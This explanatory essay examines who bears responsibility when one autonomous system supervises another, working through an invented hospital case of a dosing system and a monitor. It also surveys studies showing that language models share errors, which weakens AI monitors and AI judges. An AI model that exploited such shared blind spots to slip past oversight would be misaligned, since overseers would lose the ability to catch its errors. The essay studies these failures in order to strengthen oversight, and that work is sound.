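# Who is responsible when one autonomous system controls another

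## What is layered control, and what does it mean to be responsible?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Layered control is an arrangement in which at least one such system stands between the humans in charge and the system that acts. The system that watches, limits or directs the other is the controlling system, and the other is the controlled system. Each has a designer, the person or firm that built it, and the two designers may never have communicated. An operator, such as a hospital or a taxi company, uses both systems and decides how they work together. When the arrangement harms someone, any of these parties or the institutions around them may have contributed. Philosophers, lawyers and safety engineers have views on how to divide the responsibility.

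Layered control is older than AI. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of a fuel-injector pump, which works too fast for anyone to supervise. Engineers set its limits beforehand, and a controller enforces them. This is enough only because the engineers can fully describe the pump and every situation in which the limits must hold. Nobody can write such a description for a system that keeps learning or one that works on open roads.

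### The proposal for machine supervisors

In *Keeping AI Legal* (2016), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni divide AI programs into operational ones, which do tasks such as driving a car or granting a loan, and oversight ones, which check that the operational programs stay within the law. They call the oversight programs "AI Guardians".

They had three reasons for thinking that unaided inspectors, auditors and police could not do this job. Operational programs keep learning after release, so a certificate issued before launch becomes outdated. For example, a self-driving car may learn from the traffic around it that drivers exceed the speed limit. The programs are opaque, even to the people who wrote them. They also make many choices by themselves, sometimes against their programmers' guidelines.

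Their best illustration is a bank accused of refusing loans to Black applicants. The bank replies that it told its supplier to leave race, and stand-ins for it such as postcode, out of the software. The court must find out whether the bank told the programmers to use race, or whether the program learned from the data that race could stand in for other factors, such as class, education and geography. An expert witness cannot settle this by reading the program, so the court needs another program to examine it. Etzioni and Etzioni add that a guardian takes far less time than a human inspector and, having no interests of its own, is less likely to misuse the information.

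A shorter companion article, *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* in Communications of the ACM, outlines the jobs such programs might do. An interrogator would work out why a company's drones keep crashing. An auditor would review the treatment recommendations that software makes for intensive-care patients. A monitor in a self-driving car would keep the car's learning within the law. An enforcer would warn a military contractor about weak cyber defences and, if the contractor ignored the warnings, alert its clients or suspend its clearance. The interrogator and the auditor work after the event, so they can explain a harm but not prevent it. The monitor supervises the car while it is moving, and layered control comes from this kind of supervision.

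Etzioni and Etzioni admit to having "no new answer" to the question of who guards the guardians, and fall back on an off-switch that gives humans the last word over both kinds of program. By their own reasoning, the switch is a weak safeguard, because it helps only a person who knows when to press it, and they have just argued that no person can follow these systems in real time. The Communications of the ACM article also argues that the people who build and use the technology should have the final authority over it because they will have to answer for it. That assumes builders and users can fairly be made to answer, which is the point in dispute when one machine controls another.

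### Four forms of control

One machine can control another in at least four ways, and household examples are enough to tell them apart.

One system can raise an alarm about another. A carbon monoxide detector next to an automatic gas boiler only sounds an alarm, and the boiler keeps burning until somebody turns it off. Manheim and Homewood would call this oversight and reserve "control" for "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", a definition they take from the management literature. They also point out that an alarm prevents harm only if someone who can act hears it. Alarms still belong on the list because people who rely on them tend to stop checking for themselves.

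A controlling system can block another system's actions. For example, a circuit breaker cuts the current when a washing machine draws too much, but it cannot offer a better way of doing the washing. An article in Communications of the ACM uses the breaker, which is far cruder than the equipment it protects, to show that a guardian need not be cleverer than the system it guards, as long as that system cannot outwit or bypass it.

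A controlling system can take over from the system it controls. In a car on cruise control, for example, automatic emergency braking overrides the program that was holding the speed and stops the car. The controlling system then acts directly on the world and can cause harm that would not have happened without it. Etzioni and Etzioni mention drivers' complaints about false alarms, sudden stops that endanger the cars behind, and brakes that hold a car on a straight line while the driver tries to steer away. An override that causes harm when the controlled system was acting correctly is a bad intervention. If the controlled system errs and the controlling system does not stop it, the failure is a missed intervention.

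Finally, it can assign tasks. The dispatch program of a driverless taxi firm decides which car goes where and when, but it doesn't operate the brakes. In *Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems*, Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues (2022) illustrate such an assignment with a picnic for which Alice looks after the transport and Bob the food. If Alice is an autonomous vehicle, whoever gives her the job has to make sure that she can do it given the weather and other road users. A taxi that passes part of its task to another system starts a delegation chain.

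### An invented case

In a hypothetical hospital, a dosing system from one company proposes drug doses for the patients on a ward. A monitor from another company checks each proposal and can block it. The hospital sets the monitor's alarm threshold, which is how suspicious a dose has to look before the monitor reacts. A nurse comes only when the alarm sounds. A regulator has approved both products. One night the dosing system proposes ten times the right dose for a patient. No alarm sounds, and the patient receives the dose and suffers harm.

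This is a missed intervention, in an arrangement that combines blocking with an alarm. It is not obvious whether the arrangement is one system or two. Manheim and Homewood discuss a production line with quality control at its end, which a company may describe as a manufacturing system with a separate check or as a single system that includes the check. They leave the choice to management and warn that it affects how people run the line. The choice would also affect the argument about responsibility in the invented hospital. If the hospital bought one dosing service with a built-in check, the service failed, but if it bought two products, each company can blame the other's product.

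### Five things "responsible" can mean

If the patient's family asks who was responsible, the question has several answers because "responsible" has several meanings. *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* (Vincent, 2011) separates six and traces several common disputes about responsibility to confusion among them. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) uses four, adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The exact number matters little, and five distinctions are enough for the hospital case.

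**Causal responsibility** means having contributed to an outcome, whether or not one is to blame. Porter and colleagues use the NESS test from legal theory, which defines a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set. If a set of conditions was enough to produce the outcome, a condition in it is a cause if the rest would not have been enough without it. In the invented case, the set might consist of the tenfold proposal, a monitor that let it pass, and a threshold that allowed this. Without the proposal, there would have been no overdose. The same is true of the hospital's threshold setting if a stricter one would have caught the dose. The dosing system, the monitor and the hospital are therefore each a cause, and the test does not rank them. Because the test does not depend on minds or motives, a machine or a storm can also be a cause.

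**Forward-looking duty** is what a party has to do before anything goes wrong. Porter and colleagues divide it into tasks, moral duties and legal duties, and hold that an AI system can have only tasks because it is not a voluntary actor, meaning it cannot choose to act otherwise. On this view, the monitor had the task of stopping bad doses but owed the patient nothing. The nurse owed the patient a duty to come when the alarm sounded. No alarm sounded, so she did not breach that duty.

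Porter and colleagues also ask whether a duty was reasonable. Those who assign it should state it clearly, fit it to the context, make sure the person can carry it out, and avoid conflicts with the person's other duties. Suppose the invented hospital had also told its nurse to monitor every dose, but had given her forty patients and no screen that showed the doses. She could not practically have followed that instruction, so the hospital could not fairly blame her for the overdose.

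**Moral responsibility** means being a fitting target of blame or praise, and most accounts require that the person had some control over the outcome and some knowledge of what might follow. Porter and colleagues distinguish between attributing an outcome to people and blaming them for it. An outcome is attributable to people if they voluntarily helped to cause it and could have foreseen it, and it is then reasonable to ask them for their reasons. They deserve blame only if they also failed in a duty or took less care than others could expect of them. If the hospital's managers raised the threshold because constant false alarms were pulling nurses away from sicker patients, the setting is attributable to them and they should explain it. Whether they deserve blame depends on how good their reason is, and this one may be quite good.

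**Accountability** is the duty to explain one's conduct to others and to face consequences for it. The political scientist Dennis Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, treats responsibility as contributing to an outcome, and accountability as having to answer for the outcome or suffer sanctions. Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" to mean deserving blame, but Thompson's usage is clearer here because "blame" already covers that meaning. In the invented case, the regulator may have to justify its two approvals before a public inquiry, and so be accountable, even if the inquiry leaves its reputation intact. An engineer who knew of a flaw in the monitor, kept quiet and has since left the company may deserve plenty of blame even though nobody can summon her to answer for it.

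Accountability also raises the question of whom an agent answers to, and how. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on civilian harm caused by military teams of humans and machines, makes this point using the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI. According to the paper, the declaration treats responsibility as a relation between parties. The monitor's designer answers to the hospital under a contract, but what the designer owes the patient, who never signed anything, is a separate question.

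**Liability** is the legal duty to pay for a harm or otherwise answer for it. In English-speaking legal systems, claimants usually establish it by proving negligence. According to Porter and colleagues, they must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the duty covered that kind of harm. Other rules impose liability even on parties who behaved well. Under strict product liability, the dosing company might have to pay for a defect that careful testing had not revealed. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for the wrongs of its staff, so the hospital might have to pay for a technician who mistyped the threshold. Conversely, a visiting specialist who noticed the odd setting but did not bother to mention it may have failed the patient morally without having had a legal duty to speak.

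On Porter and colleagues' account, causal responsibility is necessary for both liability and moral responsibility, a legal duty is necessary for liability, and a lapse from some moral duty or standard of care is necessary for blame. None of these conditions is sufficient, and even the causal condition is hard to reconcile with vicarious liability, where one party is liable for what another did. An earlier version of the work, *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), uses this to criticise a recommendation by UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, which would "always" trace ethical responsibility and liability for a decision based on AI to people according to their role in the system's life cycle. But the system may cause harm even if everyone did their job properly, for example because it behaved in a way that nobody had expected. Investigators can use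 people's roles to decide whom to question, but a person's role does not show that they failed.

### Responsibility gaps and many hands

The family may go through every party and find that none meets the conditions for responsibility. This is called a responsibility gap: a harm that seems to call for a responsible party when there is none. The best-known versions of the argument come from the philosophers Andreas Matthias, who wrote about machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow, who wrote about autonomous weapons. As Porter and colleagues summarize it, the machine that does the harm is exempt from moral responsibility because it is not a moral agent, while the people and institutions around it have an excuse because they lacked sufficient control or knowledge. Some philosophers doubt that such gaps exist.

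The problem of many hands is different and older. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, observed that so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it becomes hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. There are too many candidates, and several may well be partly at fault. The two ideas are easily confused. Yazdanpanah and colleagues, for example, use "responsibility gaps" for cases in which a group is responsible but the responsibility of its individual members is unclear, which is much closer to Thompson's problem.

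Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, recommends addressing this problem by describing the outcome more narrowly. An investigator may find nobody in particular who caused the environmental damage from an oil spill, but may be able to name who skipped the usual safety precautions at the well. In the invented hospital, it is likewise better to ask who chose this threshold and what they knew about the monitor than to ask who caused the overdose.

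Thompson also rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same thing. If it cleared one official, it would clear each of the others in turn, leaving nobody to hold responsible. Even so, he expects some responsibility to remain unassigned after large disasters, because the harm can exceed the sum of the individual mistakes. He proposes appointing overseers who answer for the design of the organisation, and acknowledges the irony that this means "creating more hands". The monitor in the invented hospital also adds a hand, but on Porter and colleagues' account it cannot take on a duty or answer for neglecting it, as Thompson's human overseers can.

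## Why is responsibility harder to assign when a machine does the supervising?

The monitor may well make overdoses rarer, as the hypothetical hospital intended. But when an overdose still happens, the family has more parties to question than it would have had without a monitor, and each of them has a better excuse. There are several reasons for this, and most would apply even if both systems were simple and everybody behaved well.

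### Omissions count only against a duty

In the hypothetical case, the dosing system acted and the monitor did nothing. The pharmacist asleep at home and the patient in the next bed also did nothing, so the family must show that the monitor should have acted before they can single out its inaction.

If machines owe no duties, as Porter and colleagues hold, the duty has to belong to a person or a firm, and its content depends partly on what they promised. If the designer sold the monitor as catching 19 dosing errors out of 20, missing one is consistent with that promise, and the designer can say the product worked as described. The family would have to argue that the designer should have promised more, or that the hospital should not have relied on so limited a promise. A nurse who double-checked doses could not use this defence, because her profession and her employer expect her to catch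 a tenfold overdose and nobody would accept her missing one in 20.

### Each designer relies on the other

Designers have less reason to perfect their own layer when they know a second one exists. If the invented dosing system makes one error in 1,000 doses, it makes 100 errors in 100,000 doses. Without a monitor, halving the error rate would spare 50 patients. With a monitor that catches 19 errors out of 20, the same improvement would spare two or three. Similarly, the rarer the dosing errors are, the fewer patients a better monitor can save. Either company could decide, without being careless, that its money is better spent elsewhere. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, add that the more easily the people who design, run and regulate a system can avoid blame, the weaker their incentive to prevent harm.

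Relying on another layer for safety is sound engineering. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend assuming as little as possible about an AI component and surrounding it with simpler "guards" that engineers can understand almost completely. In the pure form of this approach, the safety argument does not rely on the AI component. This works if one team argues for the safety of the whole system. But if one company makes the dosing system and another makes the monitor, the first may regard the monitor as its guard, while the second sells it as an extra check on a system that is already safe. Neither company has then claimed that its own product is enough to protect the patient.

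### Two correct systems can make a failed pair

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish whether a program meets its specification from whether meeting it would make the whole system safe in its surroundings. They consider assumptions about the surroundings often the hardest and most error-prone part of the work. In layered control, each system's surroundings include the other system.

Suppose the hypothetical dosing system is specified to assume an adult weight of 70 kilograms when a patient's record gives none, and the monitor is specified to check that the dose fits the weight it receives. A child arrives without a recorded weight. The dosing system sends the monitor an adult dose and the assumed weight of 70 kilograms, the monitor finds that they match, and the child receives an overdose. Both companies can produce test reports showing that their product met its specification. The fault is in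 the connection between the systems, which the hospital set up, perhaps without its staff seeing either specification.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, that interactions between AI agents can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can address. They consider governance simplest where one organisation has authority over every agent. The hypothetical hospital seems to have only part of this authority. It can switch off both products running on its wards, but it cannot rewrite them, and an update from either company could change how they interact.

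### What people know, and who sets the threshold

When the hypothetical monitor raises no alarm, the nurse cannot tell whether there was no error or the monitor missed one. Her managers know little more. They can count the alarms and work out how many were false, but they learn of a missed error only if the patient falls ill and somebody checks the dose. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, calls this "feedback failure", in which signals about outcomes do not reach the overseers in time. Since moral responsibility usually requires knowledge, the monitor has weakened the case for blaming the people it was meant to help. If the hospital still names the nurse as the person in charge of dosing, it puts her in a "moral crumple zone", where a person takes the blame for something they barely controlled.

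Choosing the threshold is a further decision that is easy to overlook. In Solozobov's example from fraud detection, a model gives a payment a risk score of 0.72. The bank reviews only payments that score 0.75 or higher, so the payment goes through, and it proves fraudulent. Investigators have to ask whether the score was wrong, whether 0.75 was the right threshold for that type of payment, and whether the two together left a gap in the evidence.

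The invented monitor might also have rated the tenfold dose as suspicious but given it a score just below the hospital's threshold, so the alarm stayed silent because of the hospital's setting. Whoever sets a threshold decides which errors get through, but doesn't know which patients they will affect. A stricter setting would catch more errors but produce more false alarms, so no setting is harmless. A technician may leave the threshold at the supplier's default without seeing that as a choice, and the hospital and the monitor's designer can then each say that the other chose it.

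### Missed and bad interventions

A missed intervention begins with an error by the controlled system, so the first suspect is the designer of the hypothetical dosing system. The next suspects are the monitor's designer and whoever set the threshold too high.

When a monitor intervenes wrongly, different people may be responsible than when it fails to intervene. Suppose the monitor blocks an unusually large but correct dose of an antibiotic, and the patient's infection gets worse. The dosing company is not at fault, but the monitor's designer or whoever set the threshold too low may be. The family can also argue causation more easily, because the monitor stopped the treatment and they don't first have to show that it should have intervened.

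The hospital could be blamed in both cases, for opposite reasons. Moving the threshold wouldn't solve this, because it would only exchange one kind of harm for the other. The monitor company can share the blame for missed interventions with the dosing company, but not the blame for bad ones. This gives it a reason to build a monitor that intervenes less often, whether or not that is better for patients.

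### The arithmetic of a shared weakness

A common-cause failure, in which two systems fail together because they share a weakness, can undo most of the benefit of a second layer of protection. The probability that a dose does harm is the probability that the dosing system errs multiplied by the probability that the monitor misses an error of that kind.

Suppose the invented dosing system errs once in 1,000 doses and the monitor, independently, misses 1 error in 20. Then 1 dose in 20,000 does harm (1/1,000 × 1/20). Now suppose both companies trained their products on the same prescribing records, which contain a recurring mistake, so the monitor misses half of the dosing system's errors. Then 1 dose in 2,000 does harm (1/1,000 × 1/2). Over 100,000 doses, that means 50 harmful doses instead of 5.

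Both products could still pass their own tests. The dosing system makes errors as rarely as before. The monitor may still miss only 1 error in 20 on its designer's test set, if the errors in that set came from human prescribers. The hospital needs to know how many of this dosing system's errors the monitor misses, and neither company can measure that without the other's product.

The alarm log would not reveal a shared weakness to the hospital either. The monitor catches 95 of the 100 errors if the two systems are independent, but only 50 if they share a weakness. The hospital would therefore see fewer genuine alarms in the more dangerous arrangement, and might take this as a sign that the dosing system was working well. To discover the weakness during ordinary operation, pharmacists would have to check doses by hand, and they would need to check about 100,000 to find 100 errors.

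### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured shared errors mainly in large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and mainly on text questions. The studies below address the first calculation's assumption that a second system fails independently of the first, though none of them concerns drug doses.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on one public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. A monitor that calculates its own dose and compares it with the proposed one would not raise the alarm if both systems made the same error. The overlap was greater between models from the same company, and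 between more accurate models even when their makers and designs differed. One model from Google and one from the firm Writer gave the same answer on more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, yet Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two, and a hospital buying from both firms could not have guessed the overlap from the labels.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same pattern in newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, each picked the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always err together. With an error rate of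 about 8 per cent, this implies that when one of two such models errs, the other also errs about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent if their errors were independent. It is therefore quite realistic to assume that the invented monitor misses half of the dosing system's errors if both systems are built on models like these.

More monitors would help less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one statement follows from another. He converted their average error correlation of 0.391 into a number of independent votes with a standard formula from survey statistics:

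independent votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × correlation)

For *k* = 9 models, the result is 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings, because the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. This is less of a concern with *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which used a legal test with fixed answers. Models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent.

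A monitor checks answers rather than voting on them. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had models judge whether a given solution was correct. Checking worked better across model families than within one, and it helped less the more alike the two models were. Models that were good at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or related models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, similarly found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them.

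Choosing a different kind of monitor reduces shared failures but doesn't eliminate them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how differently 38 models work by compressing samples of their ordinary writing and measuring how much structure they shared. The most dissimilar pairs still failed together more often than chance would predict, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs. Hossain and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.07) between the leading models and small, freely available ones. But the small models were right only about two times in three, so a hospital that chose one as its monitor would give up a good deal of accuracy to gain independence.

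The exact size of these effects is uncertain. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of models from six laboratories, the correlation fell considerably but stayed positive when Hossain and colleagues graded the answers by another method. They also caution against applying their figures to very different models or tasks.

For a designer or operator who assumed the two systems would fail independently, the direction of the evidence matters more than its size. Ten years ago, a hospital could have said that nobody had reason to expect two companies' products to fail on the same patients. It can hardly say so now if both products rest on language models, and buying from two suppliers is weak evidence of care. It should have tested the pair together. Hossain and colleagues suggest measuring shared errors on a small set of examples with trusted answers, and used about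 100 in their work. A hundred ordinary doses would probably contain no errors, so the hospital in this example would need a set of difficult cases on which the dosing system often fails. It would also need permission from both companies and a staff member responsible for requesting it.

### Four responsibility gaps

These mechanisms damage more than one kind of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that what philosophers call the responsibility gap is at least four separate gaps. Complicated organisations produced these gaps long before machines could learn, and machines that learn make them worse.

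In a **culpability gap**, the kind Matthias and Sparrow described, everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of an automated car crash in which the driver, the manufacturer, its software suppliers and several public agencies all had some influence. The crash was avoidable, but none of them could have predicted or prevented it alone. In the invented hospital, three mechanisms contribute to this gap: the omission without a clear duty, the two correct systems that fail as a pair, and the shared weakness. Studies of shared errors narrow the gap because they make the shared weakness foreseeable.

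A **moral accountability gap** exists when people cannot explain to each other what they did and why. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a doctor who cannot give a patient the reasons for an AI system's diagnosis, and engineers who cannot properly discuss with one another what their work is for. In the invented case, the gap arises mainly because people learn only what the monitor passes on. The nurse can tell the family only that no alarm sounded. The gap is also wider because the two companies are separate, and neither company's engineers can explain the other's product.

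A **public accountability gap** concerns officials, who owe explanations to a public forum such as a parliament or a court. Software moves discretion from the official who meets the citizen to the programmers and data analysts behind the system, who often work for private firms. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite contractors for American states who could not or would not explain why their systems for allocating welfare benefits had gone wrong. The threshold in the invented hospital has the same effect if the hospital is public. Someone decides how much risk patients should bear by entering a number in a settings menu, and the board members may not know that anyone made that decision.

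An **active responsibility gap** exists when, before any harm occurs, the people who design or use a system do not know they are obliged to prevent it, or know but lack the ability or motivation to do so. When the two designers rely on each other, they create this gap, because each can sincerely believe that catching the rare error is the other's job. The gap also makes the other gaps more likely, since a designer who believes this will not ask for a joint test.

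The classification is not settled. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, keep the four gaps but describe the underlying problem as a mismatch between people's formal responsibility and their actual control. That description suits layered control. In the invented example, the nurse may have responsibility without control, while the technician who set the threshold had control but perhaps no formal responsibility.

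### How a second layer can clarify responsibility

A monitor can also make responsibility easier to assign, because it gives somebody a defined job and leaves a record. If the invented hospital had used the dosing system alone, its investigators might have had only the dose and the patient's chart. With a monitor, they can also look for the score, the threshold at that moment, and the name of whoever last changed the threshold. If the contract lists a tenfold overdose among the errors the monitor must catch, the family no longer has to argue about whether the monitor should have flagged the dose.

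The difficulty depends largely on how simple the monitor is. Bloomfield and Rushby want the parts that keep a system safe to be small and separate from the parts that do its ordinary work, so that engineers can check them thoroughly. For many drugs, a table of maximum doses per kilogram of body weight would stop a tenfold overdose. The table would be unlikely to share a trained model's blind spots, and anyone could see afterwards whether it had worked. A wrong weight would still defeat it, as in the case of the invented child. Some monitors cannot be this simple. A system watching a self-driving car, for example, usually needs its own AI to recognise the traffic.

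Simple rules also leave better evidence. Solozobov lists six kinds of information that investigators need to reconstruct an automated decision, including its context, its logic and any human override. By his assessment, a system of fixed rules inherently supplies five of the six, a conventional learned model supplies far fewer, and a system of AI agents that delegate tasks along a chain supplies none in full. He based these scores on his analysis of the designs and did not test working systems, but the ranking is plausible.

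Bloomfield and Rushby would treat logging as a safety function, and point to how hard it was to prove that the British Post Office's Horizon computer system had failed. But when a learned model is combined with a set of rules, Solozobov notes, separate subsystems may keep records in different formats and for different periods. If the invented dosing company deletes its records after 30 days and the family complains after 60, the monitor's log will show that a dose passed, but nobody will be able to find out why the dosing system proposed it.

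## On what grounds can each party be held responsible?

The family in the hypothetical case can learn from good records what each system did that night, but not who should answer for it. No person chose the tenfold dose or knew of it in time, so any case for holding someone responsible has to rest on something they did earlier. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, argues that people who delegate a task to a machine decide to give up control over the details and knowledge of them, and that this decision makes the outcome attributable to them even if they did not foresee it. She includes both the people who put the machine to work on the spot and those who designed it, set its limits and approved it for the job.

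Porter would blame people who were negligent, but also careful people whose purpose in using the machine did not justify the risk to others. On her account, which she describes as strict, a company could follow every procedure and still deserve blame because its product was not worth the risk.

### The designers and the known miss rate

The company that made the hypothetical dosing system could foresee that its product might sometimes propose ten times the right dose, even if it could not foresee this patient or this night, because anyone who builds such a product ought to test it for gross errors. Its most likely defence is that a monitor would catch them. That defence is good if the company had seen test results showing that this monitor caught tenfold errors. If it had only heard that hospitals usually buy a monitor, it has to defend its error rate as though the product worked alone.

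The monitor company foresaw more, because it advertised its miss rate. If the two systems err independently, as in the earlier example, about five harmful doses in every 100,000 reach patients. The company knows that number in advance, though not who the patients will be. Because these failures are predictable, they fall outside Matthias's argument that the makers of learning machines cannot be held responsible for behaviour they could not predict. List (2021) also doubts, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, that unpredictability alone would excuse a manufacturer.

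Selling a monitor with a known miss rate is not automatically wrong, because every safety device misses something. Whether selling this one is wrong under Porter's test depends on what it replaced. If nobody checked doses before, the invented monitor stops 95 of the 100 errors in every 100,000 doses. But suppose pharmacists used to check every dose by hand and missed one error in 50, and the hospital bought the monitor to save on their salaries. Harmful doses would then rise from two to five per 100,000, and patients would bear the extra risk while the hospital kept the savings. The same miss rate is much harder to defend there, and a supplier that marketed the monitor as a substitute for pharmacists would share the blame.

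A miss rate also doesn't measure how serious the missed errors are. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, compare a coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1 with one that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both are worth 4.5 on average, but hardly anyone would treat them alike. In a year, one monitor might miss 100 small errors that each keep a patient in hospital for an extra day, and another might miss a single error that keeps one patient there for an extra 100 days. A designer who looks only at the average has decided on the patients' behalf that the two monitors are equally good.

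Clatterbuck and her co-authors describe two ways of deciding how much risk an AI agent should take. The developer can fix the agent's attitude to risk, as with an off-the-shelf tool, or the agent can copy its user's attitude, as a representative would. Whoever set the threshold, whether the monitor company or the invented hospital, should answer for that choice, and the patient had no say in it either way.

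Whoever connected the two products had the best opportunity to foresee how they might fail together. They could have asked what each system does when a patient's weight is missing, or whether both companies had trained their systems on the same records. This is a strong reason to hold a specialist contractor responsible if the hospital paid them to make the pair safe, but a weak reason to blame a technician who had only an installation guide and one afternoon for the job. In the technician's case, the fault lies with whoever treated connecting two safety-critical products as routine work.

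### Tracing and the operator's earlier choices

Philosophers use "tracing" to mean blaming people for an earlier choice that led to a later failure. The usual example is a drunk driver, who may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes. She is still responsible because she chose to drink knowing she would drive. If someone had secretly drugged her tea instead, that person would be responsible.

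Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a pilot whose aircraft has a collision avoidance system. In an emergency, the pilot normally has to defer to the system because there is no time to think. Before the flight, however, the pilot should check whether the equipment will allow them to do what they ought to do, or have somebody else inspect it. A pilot who neglects this and later cannot avoid a collision may be responsible because of that neglect.

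The pilot has to rely on engineers, mechanics and inspectors, and if one of them did poor work, that person may be responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also hold that designers must not make it unduly difficult for users to check a system. A monitor company that kept its test results secret would fail in this duty and give the hospital a partial excuse.

In the invented hospital, the equivalent of the check before the flight was due before the monitor and the dosing system went into service. The managers could have asked which errors the monitor misses and whether anyone had tested the two together. If they did not ask, the overdose traces back to that omission, even though none of them was in the building that night. If they asked and received false answers, it traces back to the supplier. But unlike the drunk driver, who knew what drinking could lead to, managers who had no reason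 to suspect a particular weakness cannot be blamed merely because they bought the system.

### Meaningful human control through a second machine

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where many states and campaigners adopted it without defining it in detail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to supply a detailed account by adapting John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will. In that theory, people control an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. For machines, these two requirements become a tracking condition and a tracing condition, both of which are necessary for meaningful human control.

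Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. Getting the right answer is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did so by looking for snow, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. For the hypothetical monitor, the condition has two parts:

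- If a dose were dangerous for this patient, the monitor would stop it. A missed intervention is a failure to do this.
- If a dose were right for this patient, the monitor would let it through. A bad intervention is a failure to do this.

No system satisfies both parts every time, so someone has to decide how reliably it must do so. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave this open because the answer depends on the purpose.

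They also hold that the number of devices between a person and the outcome does not affect whether the person controls it. A hospital can therefore control doses through a monitor, and may even gain control by adding one, though perhaps only over some errors. If neither of the hypothetical systems can handle children whose weight is missing, the pair does not track the hospital's reasons for those children, however well it does so for adults. So it is better to ask whether the hospital controlled the kind of error that occurred than whether it controlled the system.

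Control also depends on what people know about the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a fuel gauge that always reads 10 per cent too high. A crew that knows this can correct for it, but a new crew that does not know will be misled. Similarly, a nurse who knows that the monitor misses one error in 20 can be somewhat cautious when it gives no warning. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, likewise argues that being able to stop a machine does not give people control if they lack the information to judge when they should.

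Veluwenkamp also thinks that later work on the tracking condition has often used the wrong kind of reasons. On Veluwenkamp's view, a system has to respond to the good reasons people actually have, not to their intentions. These can differ when someone acts on a false belief. A person who takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain has no good reason to take it if it stays dry. Suppose a manager in the invented hospital wrongly believes that nearly all alarms are false, and raises the threshold. The monitor then does exactly what he intends, but it does not respond to the good reasons for catching overdoses.

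This demand is sensible for designers but less useful for assigning blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack. They hold her culpable and count the weapon as under her control because it serves her purposes, even though those purposes are bad. If her bad purposes meant that the weapon failed the tracking condition, the theory might seem to excuse her, which would be absurd. The manager who raised the threshold is not excused either, because he chose the setting and could have checked his belief.

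The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody meets both requirements. The programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

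A second machine makes this division more likely. The engineers at the invented monitor company know the miss rate but believe that the hospital decides what to do about it. The hospital's managers accept that they are in charge of patient safety but believe that the monitor catches everything. Telling the managers the miss rate, and making sure they understand it, would give the hospital somebody who meets the condition. Managers can also reduce what they need to understand by limiting where they use the pair, for example by keeping it off the children's ward. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest separate lanes where cars cannot deal safely with cyclists.

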